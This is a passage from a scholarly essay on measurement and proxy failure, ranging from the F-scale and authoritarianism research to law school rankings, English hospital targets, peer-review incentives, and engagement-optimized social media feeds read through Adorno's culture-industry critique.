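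Education offered a second explanation. If people with little schooling agree more readily with sweeping maxims and also express more prejudice, the two scores will be related even if personality has nothing to do with it. Education can hardly account for the whole result, though. If schooling had a correlation of −0.5 with each score, that alone would produce a correlation of only 0.25 between them, well short of 0.7. Together with the habit of agreeing, it could account for a good part of the result. Quality Research International records the complaint that the authors ignored education, which is unfair, because the book has a chapter on it. Comparing people with the same amount of schooling is the more useful test.

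The sample was also younger, better educated and more middle-class than the country as a whole, and most of the subjects were volunteers. The study was designed for depth rather than coverage, and *Conclusions* conceded that only a representative study could show how much prejudice there was in America, or whether the personality pattern was generally valid. The researchers also warned that they had measured a readiness for fascism, and were "pretty much in the dark" about what else it would take for someone to become violent.

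Martin notes that most analyses left out everyone who scored in the middle of the scale. The authors themselves thought most people belonged there, so the book's vivid contrasts are between two minorities. The sociologist Edward Shils also complained that the authors had failed to look for authoritarians on the left.

### Altemeyer and later scales

People kept using the scale anyway. Gordon cites a count of more than 2,000 published studies of authoritarianism between 1950 and 1990. The Canadian psychologist Bob Altemeyer developed the most influential successor, which kept only three of the nine traits: submission to established authorities, aggression on their behalf, and conventionalism. He also balanced the wording, so that on about half of his items a person shows authoritarianism by disagreeing. Under the F-scale's scoring, the woman who mildly agrees with everything would get 5 on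 half the items of a balanced scale and 3 on the other half, which puts her at the neutral midpoint.

Altemeyer's scale, like the F-scale, has items that are openly about homosexuality. One of his reversed items is the statement that gay men and lesbians are as healthy and moral as anybody else. Respondents can see what this is about, and a finding that high scorers dislike gay people is partly circular, because that dislike already raises their scores. Martin thinks Altemeyer's work is free of the original study's technical defects and admires some of his experiments. But he thinks it has the same bias as the 1950 book, because Altemeyer looks for faults in authoritarians and takes much less interest in everyone else.

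The samples have improved. In 2019, Patrick Murray of Monmouth University's polling institute ran a survey with full-length scales for Altemeyer and John Dean, and two years later the company Morning Consult built an eight-nation survey on it. In *The April 2021 Morning Consult Eight Nation Survey*, published by The Authoritarians, Altemeyer calls the later survey the best study the field has produced and says that nothing comes close to its range or representativeness. He was hardly a neutral judge, but *The Authoritarian Personality* said in 1950 that it lacked representative national surveys of this kind.

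Political scientists often use a much shorter measure, in use since 1992, made up of four questions about which of two qualities matters more in a child, such as obedience or self-reliance. Nobody can score high by agreeing with everything, since each question offers two attractive answers, and the questions are as remote from politics as the F-scale's item on obedience. Matthew MacWilliams put them to 1,800 registered voters before the 2016 American election. He found that authoritarianism predicted support for Donald Trump among Republicans, while education and income had no significant bearing on which candidate they preferred. Gordon respects the work but objects that it treats authoritarianism as a fixed trait that explains people's politics, without asking what produced it.

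In 2026 researchers still use several rival scales and disagree about which traits belong together. Some have followed up Shils's complaint by building measures of left-wing authoritarianism. Others argue that Altemeyer's three traits may no longer explain the appeal of right-wing movements. They have gone back to the original 1950 list and tested a nine-item scale covering all nine traits on 469 people in Germany and 314 in the United States. These samples are small for such a question, but psychologists would probably not have returned to the list if they thought it was only an artefact of bad wording.

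### The group experiment

In 1950 and 1951, after Horkheimer and Adorno had returned to Frankfurt, their institute tried a different instrument, group discussions (Olick, 2007, *Collective Memory and Nonpublic Opinion*). Surveys by the occupation authorities suggested that West Germans were becoming steadily more democratic, but the institute doubted it. Franz Böhm, who wrote the preface to the published report, compared the opinions people give in public to Sunday clothes. He thought other opinions circulated behind them "like a second currency".

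The researchers also had a more basic objection to polls. Pollsters assume that each person already has an opinion on every question before anyone asks. The researchers thought people often had only vague leanings, which became clear to them when they argued with others. Someone pressed for an opinion she doesn't have will probably reach for a cliché. On this view, a better-worded question would not help, because she doesn't yet have a definite opinion to measure.

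Horkheimer's model for the group discussions was the conversation of strangers in a railway compartment. The researchers brought together more than 140 groups and presented each with a letter, supposedly from an American sergeant to his newspaper at home. The letter, which was meant to provoke and had been tried out in several versions, criticized the German character and complained that Germans refused to acknowledge what they had done under Hitler. The researchers then analysed the discussions, partly by counting and partly by interpretation, and interviewed some participants separately.

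In an essay in the report (1955), Adorno described what he called collective narcissism. He thought the participants worked hard to defend themselves against a guilt they did not consciously admit. For instance, a speaker would condemn generalizations about whole peoples, which was easy to do, and then present the Germans as victims of such generalizations.

More than 60 per cent of the participants said nothing. In a hostile review, the psychologist Peter Hofstätter (1957) argued that, with the silent participants included, the data showed an undemocratic attitude in no more than 15 per cent, about the same as in other countries. Adorno replied that there was equally little reason to assume that silent people agreed or disagreed with what they heard.

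Suppose that out of every 100 participants, 15 voiced undemocratic views, 25 voiced other views and 60 kept quiet. The 15 make up 15 per cent of the participants but 37.5 per cent of the speakers. Depending on what the silent participants thought, the true share holding undemocratic views could be anything from 15 to 75 per cent. Adorno was right that Hofstätter could not treat silence as dissent. But for the same reason, the study could not show how common these attitudes were, which was the main point in dispute between the institute and the pollsters.

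Hofstätter also objected that the method assumed *in ira veritas*, truth in anger, when people can be goaded into saying almost anything. The institute could have tested this by giving some of the groups a friendly letter, or none. Without that comparison, it is impossible to tell how much of the defensiveness was a response to the sergeant's letter. Hofstätter weakened his case by adding that no individual could be expected to take on the horror of Auschwitz. Adorno answered that its victims had had to do so, and accused Hofstätter of declaring the method useless in order to deny its findings. This was a fair response to the remark about Auschwitz, but it did not address the objection about provocation.

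Olick later compared the discussions with West German political speech and newspaper coverage from the same period, and found much the same attitudes. He takes this as confirmation that Adorno was right to worry about German political culture. The similarity also suggests that the opinions were less hidden than the institute had supposed, and that careful readers of the press could have found many of them without the group discussions.

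### Adorno's remarks and his defence

Adorno had doubts about the F-scale study before it appeared. In 1948 he wrote "Remarks on *The Authoritarian Personality*", intended as the last chapter, but the book came out without it and the text stayed in Horkheimer's archive until 2016. Mansour says it is unclear why the chapter was left out. Gordon thinks its argument was too radical for Adorno's co-authors.

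In the "Remarks", Adorno said that the study recorded only reactions and took the economy, propaganda and the general cultural climate for granted. He held that the main causes of prejudice were social forces far stronger than any individual's mind. He criticized American research for its "democratic bias", the belief that researchers can learn what will happen in society by sampling many people's opinions, as though a product succeeded or failed purely because of what buyers think. The high scorers seemed to him to look for the conventional thing to do rather than decide anything themselves. They were better adjusted to American society than the low scorers, at least on the surface, and he concluded that they were also more typical of their time.

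His evidence for this last step is weaker than it looks. He relied on the study's finding that high scorers conform to the values of their society. But conventionalism was the first of the nine traits the team had written into the scale, so people who conform were bound to score higher.

Ferreira da Costa (2020), in *Critical anthropology*, reads the "Remarks" as an answer in advance to the charges that the study reduced people to data and explained society by psychology. On her account, Adorno held that society produces prejudice but that individuals get some emotional satisfaction from it, and so help to pass it on. A milder version of his view did reach print in *Conclusions*, which compares changing the potential fascist to ridding the world of neurosis or nationalism. People can do these things only by changing society. Sanford, who wrote the passage, thought Adorno might have influenced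 it.

In the memoir he wrote at the end of his life, which also recalls the radio project, Adorno defended *The Authoritarian Personality* mainly for its questions and placed little weight on its statistics. He said he and his colleagues had never meant to prove or disprove their theory with the findings, and had only drawn specific research questions from it. This is a reasonable defence of an exploratory study, but it gives readers no reason to accept the theory, and the book presents its results as a discovery about people.

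Adorno did not reject measurement in principle. He helped write items for a seven-point scale, signed a chapter about its reliability, and later defended the study without apologizing for having counted. His reservations were about what the scores could explain. The interviews were meant to supply what the scores left out, but here the study fell short of Adorno's own standard. When Mack's account of his father did not fit the category his answers had put him in, the researchers kept the category.

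## Field studies of institutions that are ranked and audited

The people who filled in the F-scale had nothing to gain from a high or low score, but every spring a law school's dean learns the school's rank, as does anyone thinking of applying, teaching or donating there. Sociologists were slow to study how such rankings affect institutions. In *The Sociology of Quantification*, Berman and Hirschman (2018) recall that Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens complained in 2008 that the discipline paid little attention to the spread of numbers. By 2018 there was a large literature, much of which grew out of an earlier article by Espeland and Stevens.

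### Putting unlike things on one scale

Espeland and Stevens (1998), in *Commensuration as a Social Process*, define commensuration as the comparison of different entities according to a common metric, as in prices, cost-benefit ratios and league tables. The idea draws on Marx, for whom exchange turned weaving and tailoring into quantities of one substance. It also draws on Weber's account of rationalization, and Espeland and Stevens call commensuration one of the crucial vehicles of rationalization.

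The third influence is the German sociologist Georg Simmel, who wrote about the calculating character of modern times in *The Philosophy of Money* (1900). Simmel thought that people who get used to pricing things start asking how much a thing is worth and forget to ask what it is. But he also thought money had freed people, since a peasant who owed his lord coins instead of honey no longer had to keep bees and could grow whatever he liked.

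Espeland and Stevens add that commensuration takes work, and that people can refuse to take part. Espeland had studied a proposed dam in Arizona that would have flooded the Yavapai reservation at Fort McDowell. Federal planners compared the alternatives on common scales and offered compensation for the land. Many Yavapai replied that the land had no price because it was part of who they were, so neither a more accurate valuation nor a higher offer would have met their objection.

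Counting things requires first deciding which ones belong together. Mennicken and Espeland (2019), in *What's New with Numbers?*, trace part of the field to officials at the French statistics institute INSEE, who became interested in the history of social classifications when they had to update the institute's own. Law school rankings are an example of the second-order measures the paper also describes, which combine other measures into an index or a ranking and often "take on a life of their own".

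### The law school study

The magazine *U.S. News & World Report* publishes the best-known rankings of American law schools. For *Rankings and Reactivity*, Espeland and Sauder (2007) interviewed well over a hundred administrators and professors about how their schools dealt with these rankings. They were studying reactivity, which means that people change their behaviour because somebody is measuring them. Experimenters usually regard it as contamination.

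At the time, 40 per cent of a school's score came from surveys of its reputation among academics, lawyers and judges. Another 25 per cent came from how selective its admissions were, 20 per cent from how its graduates fared, mainly in finding jobs, and 15 per cent from resources such as spending and staff. Espeland and Sauder identified two mechanisms by which the rank changes the schools.

One effect of rankings is the self-fulfilling prophecy. Suppose a school slips from 48th to 53rd because of a tiny difference in its score. Some strong applicants go elsewhere, which lowers the test scores of the next class. Professors at other schools, who rate nearly two hundred institutions and know few of them well, remember the lower rank when they fill in the survey. The university's president may also put money into a department with better prospects. Each of these reactions lowers the school's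 next score, so a ranking that was wrong at first can become accurate.

The other mechanism is commensuration, which means measuring different things on a common scale. A school that teaches local people in the evenings and sends them into small practices used to be a different kind of school from Yale, but the ranking turns it into a much worse version of the same kind. The ranking also gives readers an exact distance between any two schools, and so a reason to care about a five-place difference that may mean nothing.

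Espeland and Sauder group the effects of rankings into three categories. Schools moved resources, for example into glossy brochures for the academics who vote in the survey and into scholarships for applicants with high test scores. Jobs also changed, as careers staff spent time tracking down graduates to establish that they were employed and had less time to advise students. Finally, schools gamed the rankings by improving their numbers without improving what the numbers were supposed to measure.

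For years *U.S. News* counted only full-time students, so a school could raise its median admission test score by moving low-scoring students to a part-time programme. If five full-time students have scores of 150, 155, 160, 165 and 170, the median is 160. Moving the two lowest-scoring students to the part-time programme raises it to 165, although the school is teaching the same five people.

Interviews can show how a ranking affects decisions, because a dean can explain why money went to one kind of scholarship and not another, but they are poor evidence of how much the ranking matters. A dean who wants to cut aid for poorer students may find it convenient to blame a magazine's ranking. Sauder and Lancaster, in *Do Rankings Matter?*, therefore analyzed admissions figures for 1996 to 2003. They found that a school's rank affected both where students applied and whom the school admitted, and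 that for some schools the change in the student body affected later ranks. Small differences in the score are partly random, which strengthens their case because a school can drop a few places without becoming worse. But some schools fall in the rankings because they are in decline, and applicants might have noticed the decline even if no ranking had been published.

Neither study shows that American lawyers became worse trained, because nobody had an independent measure of legal education from before the rankings to compare with one from after. There is strong evidence that the rankings changed what schools did and made some of the reported figures less informative. The people interviewed were well placed to judge whether students were worse off as a result, but they also had reasons to dislike being ranked.

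### The rankings since 2007

Espeland and Sauder continued the research in *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), which draws on more than 200 in-depth interviews, according to the Russell Sage Foundation's *New RSF Book Engines of Anxiety in the News*. By then *U.S. News* and the American Bar Association had tightened the rules for reporting graduates' jobs, so a job in a beauty salon no longer counted the same as one in a law firm. In an interview about the book, Sauder said the new rules had not scared the schools: "It's a continual game." *U.S. News* had also begun to count part-time students, but a school could still reject an applicant with a low score and admit that person a year later as a transfer.

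In November 2022 the law schools at Yale and Harvard announced that they would stop supplying data to *U.S. News*, and dozens of others followed. They complained, among other things, that the formula penalized schools for funding graduates who went into public-interest work. *U.S. News* ranked the schools anyway, using figures they had to publish, but it changed the formula. In the 2023 edition the weight of the reputation surveys fell to 25 per cent, and the combined weight of employment and bar examination results rose to 58 per cent. Long-term, full-time legal fellowships funded by the school now counted in full. The new formula is probably a better measure of what students want from a law school, but it also gives schools with spare money a new way to raise their employment rates, by funding fellowships for their graduates.

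Reactivity is easy to confuse with the use of a bad proxy and with reification. A bad proxy can mislead even if nobody reacts to it, as an exam does when luck decides who comes top, and people can react to a good measure. Reification, in Lukács's sense, happens when people come to experience arrangements they have made as laws. This only partly describes the deans, who knew that a magazine had chosen the weights and did not mistake the ranking for a fact of nature. Many of them thought the weights were silly. Yet each dean alone could only adjust their calculations to the ranking, much as Lukács's mill-owner does with the market. The 2022 revolt showed that the deans could change the formula by acting together, though they could not get out of the ranking.

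### Waiting times in English hospitals

Reactivity is sometimes the whole purpose of a measure. From 2001 the British government rated every hospital trust in England from zero to three stars, based largely on a few waiting-time targets. Managers of trusts with no stars risked losing their jobs, and critics called the system "targets and terror".

Reported performance improved quickly. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, note that 23 per cent of emergency patients spent more than four hours in the department in 2002, compared with 5.3 per cent in three months of 2004. They then list ways trusts had produced such figures. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of treating them within four hours, because the time was counted only from when patients entered the department. Ambulance services had to reach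 most life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and inspectors found that about a third of the services had "corrected" some of their recorded times.

In the worst case they cite, Bristol Eye Hospital met its target for new outpatients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost some of their vision over two years as a result. This closely resembles the theorem about omitted features, in which an optimizer takes resources from whatever the proxy leaves out.

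Bevan and Hood thought that targets depend on assuming that the part of a service officials measure can stand for the whole and that managers will not game the figures. They complained that nobody had audited the data well enough to know how much of the reported improvement was real, though they did not conclude that it was fake. They proposed closer inspection and less predictable targets.

*Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper and colleagues, 2010) estimates how England's targets affected waits for planned operations by comparing England with Scotland, which had a similar health service with the same history but did not impose such targets. In an invented example, the share of patients waiting more than six months falls from 28 to 10 per cent in England and from 24 to 16 per cent in Scotland. If England's share would also have fallen by 8 points without the targets, the targets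 account for the other 10 points of its 18-point fall.

Propper and colleagues found that the targets reduced waiting times. They also looked for the damage expected under Goodhart's law, such as less activity in areas without targets or patients leaving hospital in worse health, and found no apparent sign of it. Their result depends on the assumption that England gained no other advantage over Scotland at the same time, which they could support but not prove.

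Both accounts can be correct. Harm to 25 patients at one eye hospital would barely change a national average, and Bevan and Hood's examples do not show how common such harm was. The target for operations was also closer to its goal than law school rankings are, because a long wait is itself bad for most patients. Managers could therefore do a lot of good by shortening waits honestly, and English waits in 2001 were long enough to leave plenty of room for that.

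### Programmers told to double their output

Honest improvement is harder to recognize the further a measure is from its goal. Suppose a software firm orders its programmers to double their output using AI. It measures output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that other programmers review before accepting. Pull requests per programmer double, and the share that the firm later reverses does not rise.

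The number of code changes and the share later reversed cannot alone show how much more useful software the firm is producing. The steady share of reversals would be evidence against the flood of bad code that a crude reading of Goodhart's law would predict, but it is also a proxy. If the firm used to reverse 3 changes in 100, it now reverses 6 in 200, so somebody has twice as many mistakes to deal with. A developer can also double the count by splitting one change into two smaller ones, which takes no extra code and need not cause any reversals.

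Counting finished releases would come closer to answering that question. If coding activity at the firm triples while releases rise by only 50%, each release involves twice as much coding activity as before.

This would look like Goodhart's law but could have a different cause. Code has to go through review, testing and release decisions, and if those steps are no faster, more code will pile up in front of them. Coding activity would then become a worse guide to output, even at a company that never rewarded it, because code had become easier to produce. A company that does reward it will have both problems and may find them hard to tell apart.

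### What holds proxy failure in check

Hospital waits improved, while law schools kept finding new ways to game their rankings. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) look for an explanation of such results that also covers brains, markets and animals. They argue that whenever somebody rewards or selects by an imperfect proxy, this creates a pressure that tends to make the proxy a worse approximation of the goal. The failure is often only partial, they add, because other forces counteract this pressure.

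One such force is the response of whoever uses the proxy. When *U.S. News* closes a loophole, the schools find another, so the measure may stay about as informative as before while the expense grows. John and colleagues call this a proxy treadmill. Human pregnancy may be a biological example. An embryo produces a hormone that keeps the pregnancy going, and the mother's body can treat the amount as a sign that the embryo is healthy. Embryos that produced more of the hormone survived more often, so the amount rose over evolutionary time, and mothers' bodies adjusted to the new level.

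The need for profit also limits how far a firm's internal targets can diverge from what they are meant to measure, although profit is itself an imperfect proxy. A firm may judge its sales staff by the number of calls they make, but if the calls stop producing sales, the firm loses money and has to change the target or close. The law schools faced little of this pressure, since a school that gamed its way up the ranking attracted better applicants and more money.

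Mennicken and Espeland warn against unifying accounts of quantification, because the same number can have different effects in different places. Their warning does not refute John and colleagues, who claim only that the pressure is always present. But if some unspecified constraint may cancel that pressure, the claim is compatible with almost any outcome, so useful predictions require knowing the constraints in a particular case.

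A recent model of scientific peer review specifies one of them, which is checking. You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, suppose that reviewers properly verify a paper with probability q and otherwise judge it by appearances. An author divides one unit of effort between sound work, e, and polish, 1 − e. The author's expected score is

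f(e) + (1 − q)γ(1 − e),

where f is the return on sound work and γ is how well polish pays when nobody checks. The author adds sound work until a little more of it would earn no more than the same effort spent on polish.

With f(e) = 2e − e² and γ = 1, an author does best to put 90 per cent of their effort into sound work if reviewers verify 80 per cent of papers, and 60 per cent if they verify 20 per cent. If AI writing tools tripled the return on polish and reviewers verified 20 per cent of papers, the author would do best to put no effort into sound work.

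You et al. point out that a journal's record can make a field look fairly healthy after its authors have lost their reason to do careful work. Their formula gives a correlation of about 0.78 between score and quality when reviewers verify only 20 per cent of papers, if the errors in unverified judgements vary as much as the papers' true quality does.

They call this collapse the default destiny of peer review if checking does not expand. That claim is too strong for a model that leaves out punishment. In their formula, an author who fails a check loses only the benefit of the polish. If a failed check could end a career, rare checks might be enough, as they are for tax returns. The model still helps explain the English ambulance times, since officials had made jobs depend on figures they seldom verified.

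### When people come to want the number

In all these cases people could still tell the measure from the goal. A dean who moved weak students to the evening programme knew that this did not teach anyone law. What C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture may be worse, and the mathematical models leave it out. A person whose values are rich, or still developing, enters a setting that offers a simple version of them, usually a number, and the simple version takes over in the person's reasoning. For example, someone buys a step counter to get healthier and ends up caring about steps.

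Nguyen uses the law school study as an illustration. Without a ranking, applicants had to ask whether they wanted to practise corporate law or defend tenants, and which schools would suit them. When a ranking was available, many assumed that they wanted the best school that would take them, and accepted the magazine's definition of "best". This could happen without any gaming, even if the ranking were accurate by its own standard and the applicants got exactly what they had come to want.

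His main objection is that such values come ready-made. People normally adjust what they care about in the light of experience, as when someone who took up running for fitness discovers that the company matters more. A metric has to be the same for everyone so that institutions can compare people, so one person cannot adapt it. Neth agrees that something goes wrong in these cases but finds it unclear what the problem is, because simplified values also have advantages, such as helping people make decisions when their full values are too complicated to apply. An applicant who has forty brochures and doesn't know what tenants' lawyers do may be better off with the ranking.

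Value capture is hard to identify in the field because someone who has adopted a metric as their own goal can behave the same way as someone who pursues it strategically. Mennicken and Espeland describe a software developer, Mark Koester, whose published figures for 2017 included 2,137 completed tasks, 2,941 kilometres of running and 21,687 pages from 62 books. Nobody paid him by the page, so choosing easier books to raise the total would suggest value capture, but the total alone cannot show it.

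Experiments can separate the effect of counting from the effect of reward. In *The Hidden Cost of Personal Quantification*, Jordan Etkin (2016) reports experiments in which some people kept track of how much they walked, read or coloured in, and others did the same things without counting. Those who counted tended to do more but enjoy it less, and they were less inclined to carry on afterwards. Counting had these drawbacks even without a prize or ranking. But Etkin's subjects mostly seem to have found that counting made a pleasant activity feel like work, whereas Nguyen's step-counter can't stop caring about the number.

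## The culture industry and media optimized for engagement

Horkheimer and Adorno used the term "culture industry" for the standardized commercial production of entertainment and of the demand for it. *The Culture Industry*, a chapter of their *Dialectic of Enlightenment* (1944), describes films, radio and magazines as a single system whose products are all fundamentally alike.

Horkheimer and Adorno used the phrase "mass culture" in their drafts. Adorno explained in *Culture Industry Reconsidered*, an essay from 1963, that they dropped it because it suggested a popular art that arises spontaneously from the public. He also warned readers not to take "industry" too literally, since the word refers more to standardized products and organized distribution than to how people make a film or a song.

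### Standard songs and the appearance of choice

Adorno's most detailed account of standardization is *On Popular Music*, a 1941 article on American hit songs. He writes that the chorus of a hit has 32 bars and a range of an octave and one note, and that each part begins and ends with the same basic harmonies. A songwriter can add complications in between, but the song always returns to the familiar pattern.

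Adorno considered music standardized if its parts were interchangeable, even if it was complex. He thought that stock jazz arrangements were rhythmically more complicated than the early Viennese classics, but that the opening of one chorus could replace the opening of countless others. A theme in the introduction to Beethoven's Seventh Symphony, by contrast, gets its meaning from what surrounds it.

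Pseudo-individualization is Adorno's term for giving standardized products the appearance of free choice. A publisher wants a song that resembles every other current hit but has one feature, such as an unusual chord, that people can recognize it by. Adorno thought listeners who chose between "swing" and "sweet" bands were mostly choosing between labels. The 1944 chapter makes the same point about cars from Chrysler and General Motors, and about market researchers who divide consumers by income into red, green and blue areas on a chart.

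Adorno's history of these standards describes something like optimization. Songwriters competed, and whenever a song succeeded, hundreds of others copied it, down to the proportions between its elements. A few large firms then adopted the patterns that had sold best and refused to promote anything else, which fixed the patterns and limited what could be sold.

### A vote that the industry inspires

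Entertainment companies defended their products by pointing to demand. Adorno and Horkheimer replied that the industry "submits to the vote which it has itself inspired". Suppose a studio makes nine westerns and one comedy, advertises the westerns heavily and sells most of its tickets for those films. The next year it makes ten westerns. Its box-office figures are accurate and nobody forced the audience to buy tickets, but they do not show what people would have chosen if the studio had made and advertised five of each.

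Horkheimer and Adorno did not claim that companies create wants from nothing. They noted that the film industry had reorganized shortly before the First World War by deliberately following the public's tastes, as recorded at the box office. Adorno's essay "Free Time", in the later collection *The Culture Industry*, uses camping as an example. German youth movements had slept under the stars as a protest against the tedium of middle-class life. Manufacturers could not have sold tents and camper vans if nobody had longed to get away, but they took over this longing and enlarged it. Adorno gives no method for measuring how much of the resulting demand came from the campers themselves.

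### Audiences who see through it

According to *Adorno and the political economy of communication*, many scholars of culture later turned away from Adorno and criticized his work as elitist. Some of them asked audiences what they got from popular entertainment, which Adorno had seldom done. In *Reading the Romance* (1984), for example, Janice Radway interviewed women who read formulaic love stories and found that they used reading to claim time for themselves in days otherwise spent looking after other people. A critic who studies only the plots would miss this use. Adorno and Horkheimer had noticed something similar at the cinema, where a housewife could sit for a few hours with nobody watching her, but they thought this benefit had nothing to do with the film.

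Adorno came to doubt that audiences were as gullible as the theory implied. In "Free Time", written near the end of his life, he describes a study of how Germans reacted to the wedding of Princess Beatrix of the Netherlands and the German diplomat Claus von Amsberg. Television and magazines had covered the wedding incessantly, and researchers at his institute expected viewers to take it as seriously as the media did. Interviewers asked for immediate reactions, then asked control questions about the wedding's political significance. Many people who had watched breathlessly judged its importance soberly.

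Adorno admitted that the institute's expectations had been too simple, and called the study a textbook example of how empirical research can correct critical theory. He concluded that people accept such entertainment "with a kind of reservation". He declined to say what proportion of viewers had reacted this way, and the institute had not finished analysing the interviews, so the study is evidence that some viewers were sceptical but does not establish how many.

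Such findings are consistent with the 1944 chapter, whose last sentence says that consumers feel compelled to use the industry's products even though they see through them. In "Free Time", however, Adorno concedes that the viewers' reservations limit the industry's power, which means that different answers from them would have supported the original theory better.

Adorno conceded less about harm. In the 1963 essay, he granted that research had produced no "airtight case" that particular products make people regress, but he thought it safe to assume that they do, because steady drops hollow out a stone. This comparison assumes that repeated exposure has a lasting effect on people, which a researcher would want to test.

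### What people click on and what they say they want

If the thesis is right, what people watch or click on should differ from what they endorse on reflection. A company that maximizes views and clicks should also change what people want, and its output should become more uniform. Researchers can check these predictions, and although those who study social media feeds were not testing Adorno, some of their results are relevant.

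Social media companies rank posts by predicting how each user will react. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for at least two minutes. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked whether people wanted to see the tweets the algorithm chose for them.

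In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each person, and also gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like them.

The political tweets the algorithm selected were 0.75 standard deviations angrier than those in the chronological feed. If the ratings followed bell curves, a random political tweet the algorithm selected would be angrier than a random one from the chronological feed about 70% of the time. The algorithm's selection also worsened readers' feelings about their political opponents by 0.17 standard deviations.

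Participants wanted the political tweets the algorithm chose less than the chronological ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. On the same assumption, they would prefer the chronological tweet about 55% of the time. For tweets on all subjects, they slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, by 0.06 standard deviations.

Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithmic feed than with the chronological one. So for political tweets, greater engagement came with less of what users said they wanted, as a critic of engagement would expect. For the feed as a whole, the proxy and the stated preference both rose, though the stated preference rose only by a tiny amount.

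Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preferences by choosing the ten tweets each person most wanted from the roughly twenty in the survey. These were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's selection, mainly because the simulated feed dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. But attacks on the other side stayed about as common. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, they greatly reduced it without increasing the share of tweets from the reader's own side.

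So people's considered answers are not a neutral standard either. Adorno would have expected this, since he thought society shapes what people say they like as well as what they buy. Replacing clicks with surveys gives a better proxy in some respects, but someone still has to decide whether a feed should give people the partisan material they ask for.

The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the audit covers a single point in time. The algorithm also influences which accounts people follow over time, so it had already partly shaped the chronological feed.

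### Whether a feed changes its users

In the best-known experiment on this question, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones during the 2020 American election. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the change altered the political content people saw and reduced the time they spent on the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their attitudes or on polarization.

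Gauthier and colleagues suspected that turning an algorithm off might not undo its earlier effects. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned users of X (formerly Twitter) to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. About 1,200 of the 4,965 Americans who completed the study had previously used the chronological feed and the rest the algorithmic one, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

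Switching the algorithm on made opinions about policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 41 per cent of those who switched held a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, although that part of the study had about three times as many participants. Neither change significantly affected people's party identification, their hostility to the other party or their well-being.

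The asymmetry probably stems from which accounts people follow. Among participants who shared their account names, 11.7 per cent of those who switched to the algorithmic feed followed at least one conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who did not switch. According to the University of St.Gallen's summary of the study, users kept following such accounts after the algorithm was turned off, so it still influenced their chronological feeds.

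This is the closest feed research has come to the cycle Adorno and Horkheimer described. The platform's recommendations helped to produce each user's list of followed accounts, yet the list looks like a record of the user's free choices, and the platform can cite it as one. The effect is small, though, and people who had chosen the chronological feed before the study may respond differently from everyone else. The experiment also cannot show that maximizing engagement moved opinion to the right, because an algorithm with another purpose might have promoted the same accounts.

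In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move hostile and anti-democratic posts up or down in the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days. This changed how warmly participants felt towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. The researchers altered one kind of content directly, which may be why they found an effect where the broader comparison of feeds did not.

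The evidence is weaker for the common criticism that YouTube's recommendations lead people step by step to extreme videos. Milli and colleagues cite later studies in which users often reached extreme channels through links on other sites and through subscriptions, which suggests that many of them were looking for such material.

### When the standard moves

A system might change people's tastes without anyone intending it, because the change can lead them to watch more. For example, a hypothetical viewer watches half of the gardening videos a platform shows her and 40 per cent of the quiz clips. Each quiz clip it shows her raises her chance of watching the next one by one percentage point, up to 80 per cent. A program that always picks the video she is most likely to watch next will show her only gardening, and she will watch about 50 videos out of 100. A program that plans ahead to maximise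 the total she watches will show her only quiz clips. She will watch fewer at first, but about 72 out of 100 overall.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll and colleagues (2022) argued that a system trained to maximize long-term engagement has an incentive to shift users' preferences towards whatever is easiest to satisfy. In simulations, they trained a model on records of past behaviour to predict how users' preferences would respond to a new recommender. They then penalized recommenders for moving preferences too far from where they would have gone without interference, and found that these recommenders could avoid manipulation and still generate engagement. The work shows that the incentive exists and that designers can counteract it, but because the users were simulated, it doesn't show how strongly real platforms act on it.

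The mathematical models of proxy failure keep the true objective fixed, so anyone who knows the formula can calculate the loss. But the quiz-clip viewer's tastes change. The second program gave her 100 recommendations of the kind she originally liked less, yet it served her final tastes very well, and she will probably say so if the platform surveys her at the end. Whether the proxy failed depends on which of her preferences should count, and no one can determine that from her viewing figures.

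This also differs from value capture, in which a person adopts a simple score as a goal. The viewer has come to want quiz clips, and she need not know that the platform keeps a score.

The viewer's original tastes are not automatically the right standard. A good music teacher also changes what pupils enjoy, and few pupils would want their old preferences back. Carroll and colleagues suggest comparing a change with what would have happened without the system. Adorno could object that advertisers, schools and other media would have shaped the viewer's tastes anyway, so this baseline has no special authority.

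Adorno's standard was whether the culture industry hinders the development of people who "judge and decide consciously". This would distinguish the teacher from the platform if the teacher's pupils learn to hear more in a piece and can explain why they prefer it, while the platform's viewers only become easier to please. The standard applies to how people change, regardless of how satisfied they are afterwards. Researchers could test parts of it, for instance by checking whether people who have used a feed for a year can still find and enjoy things it does not recommend.

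### Whether everything sounds the same

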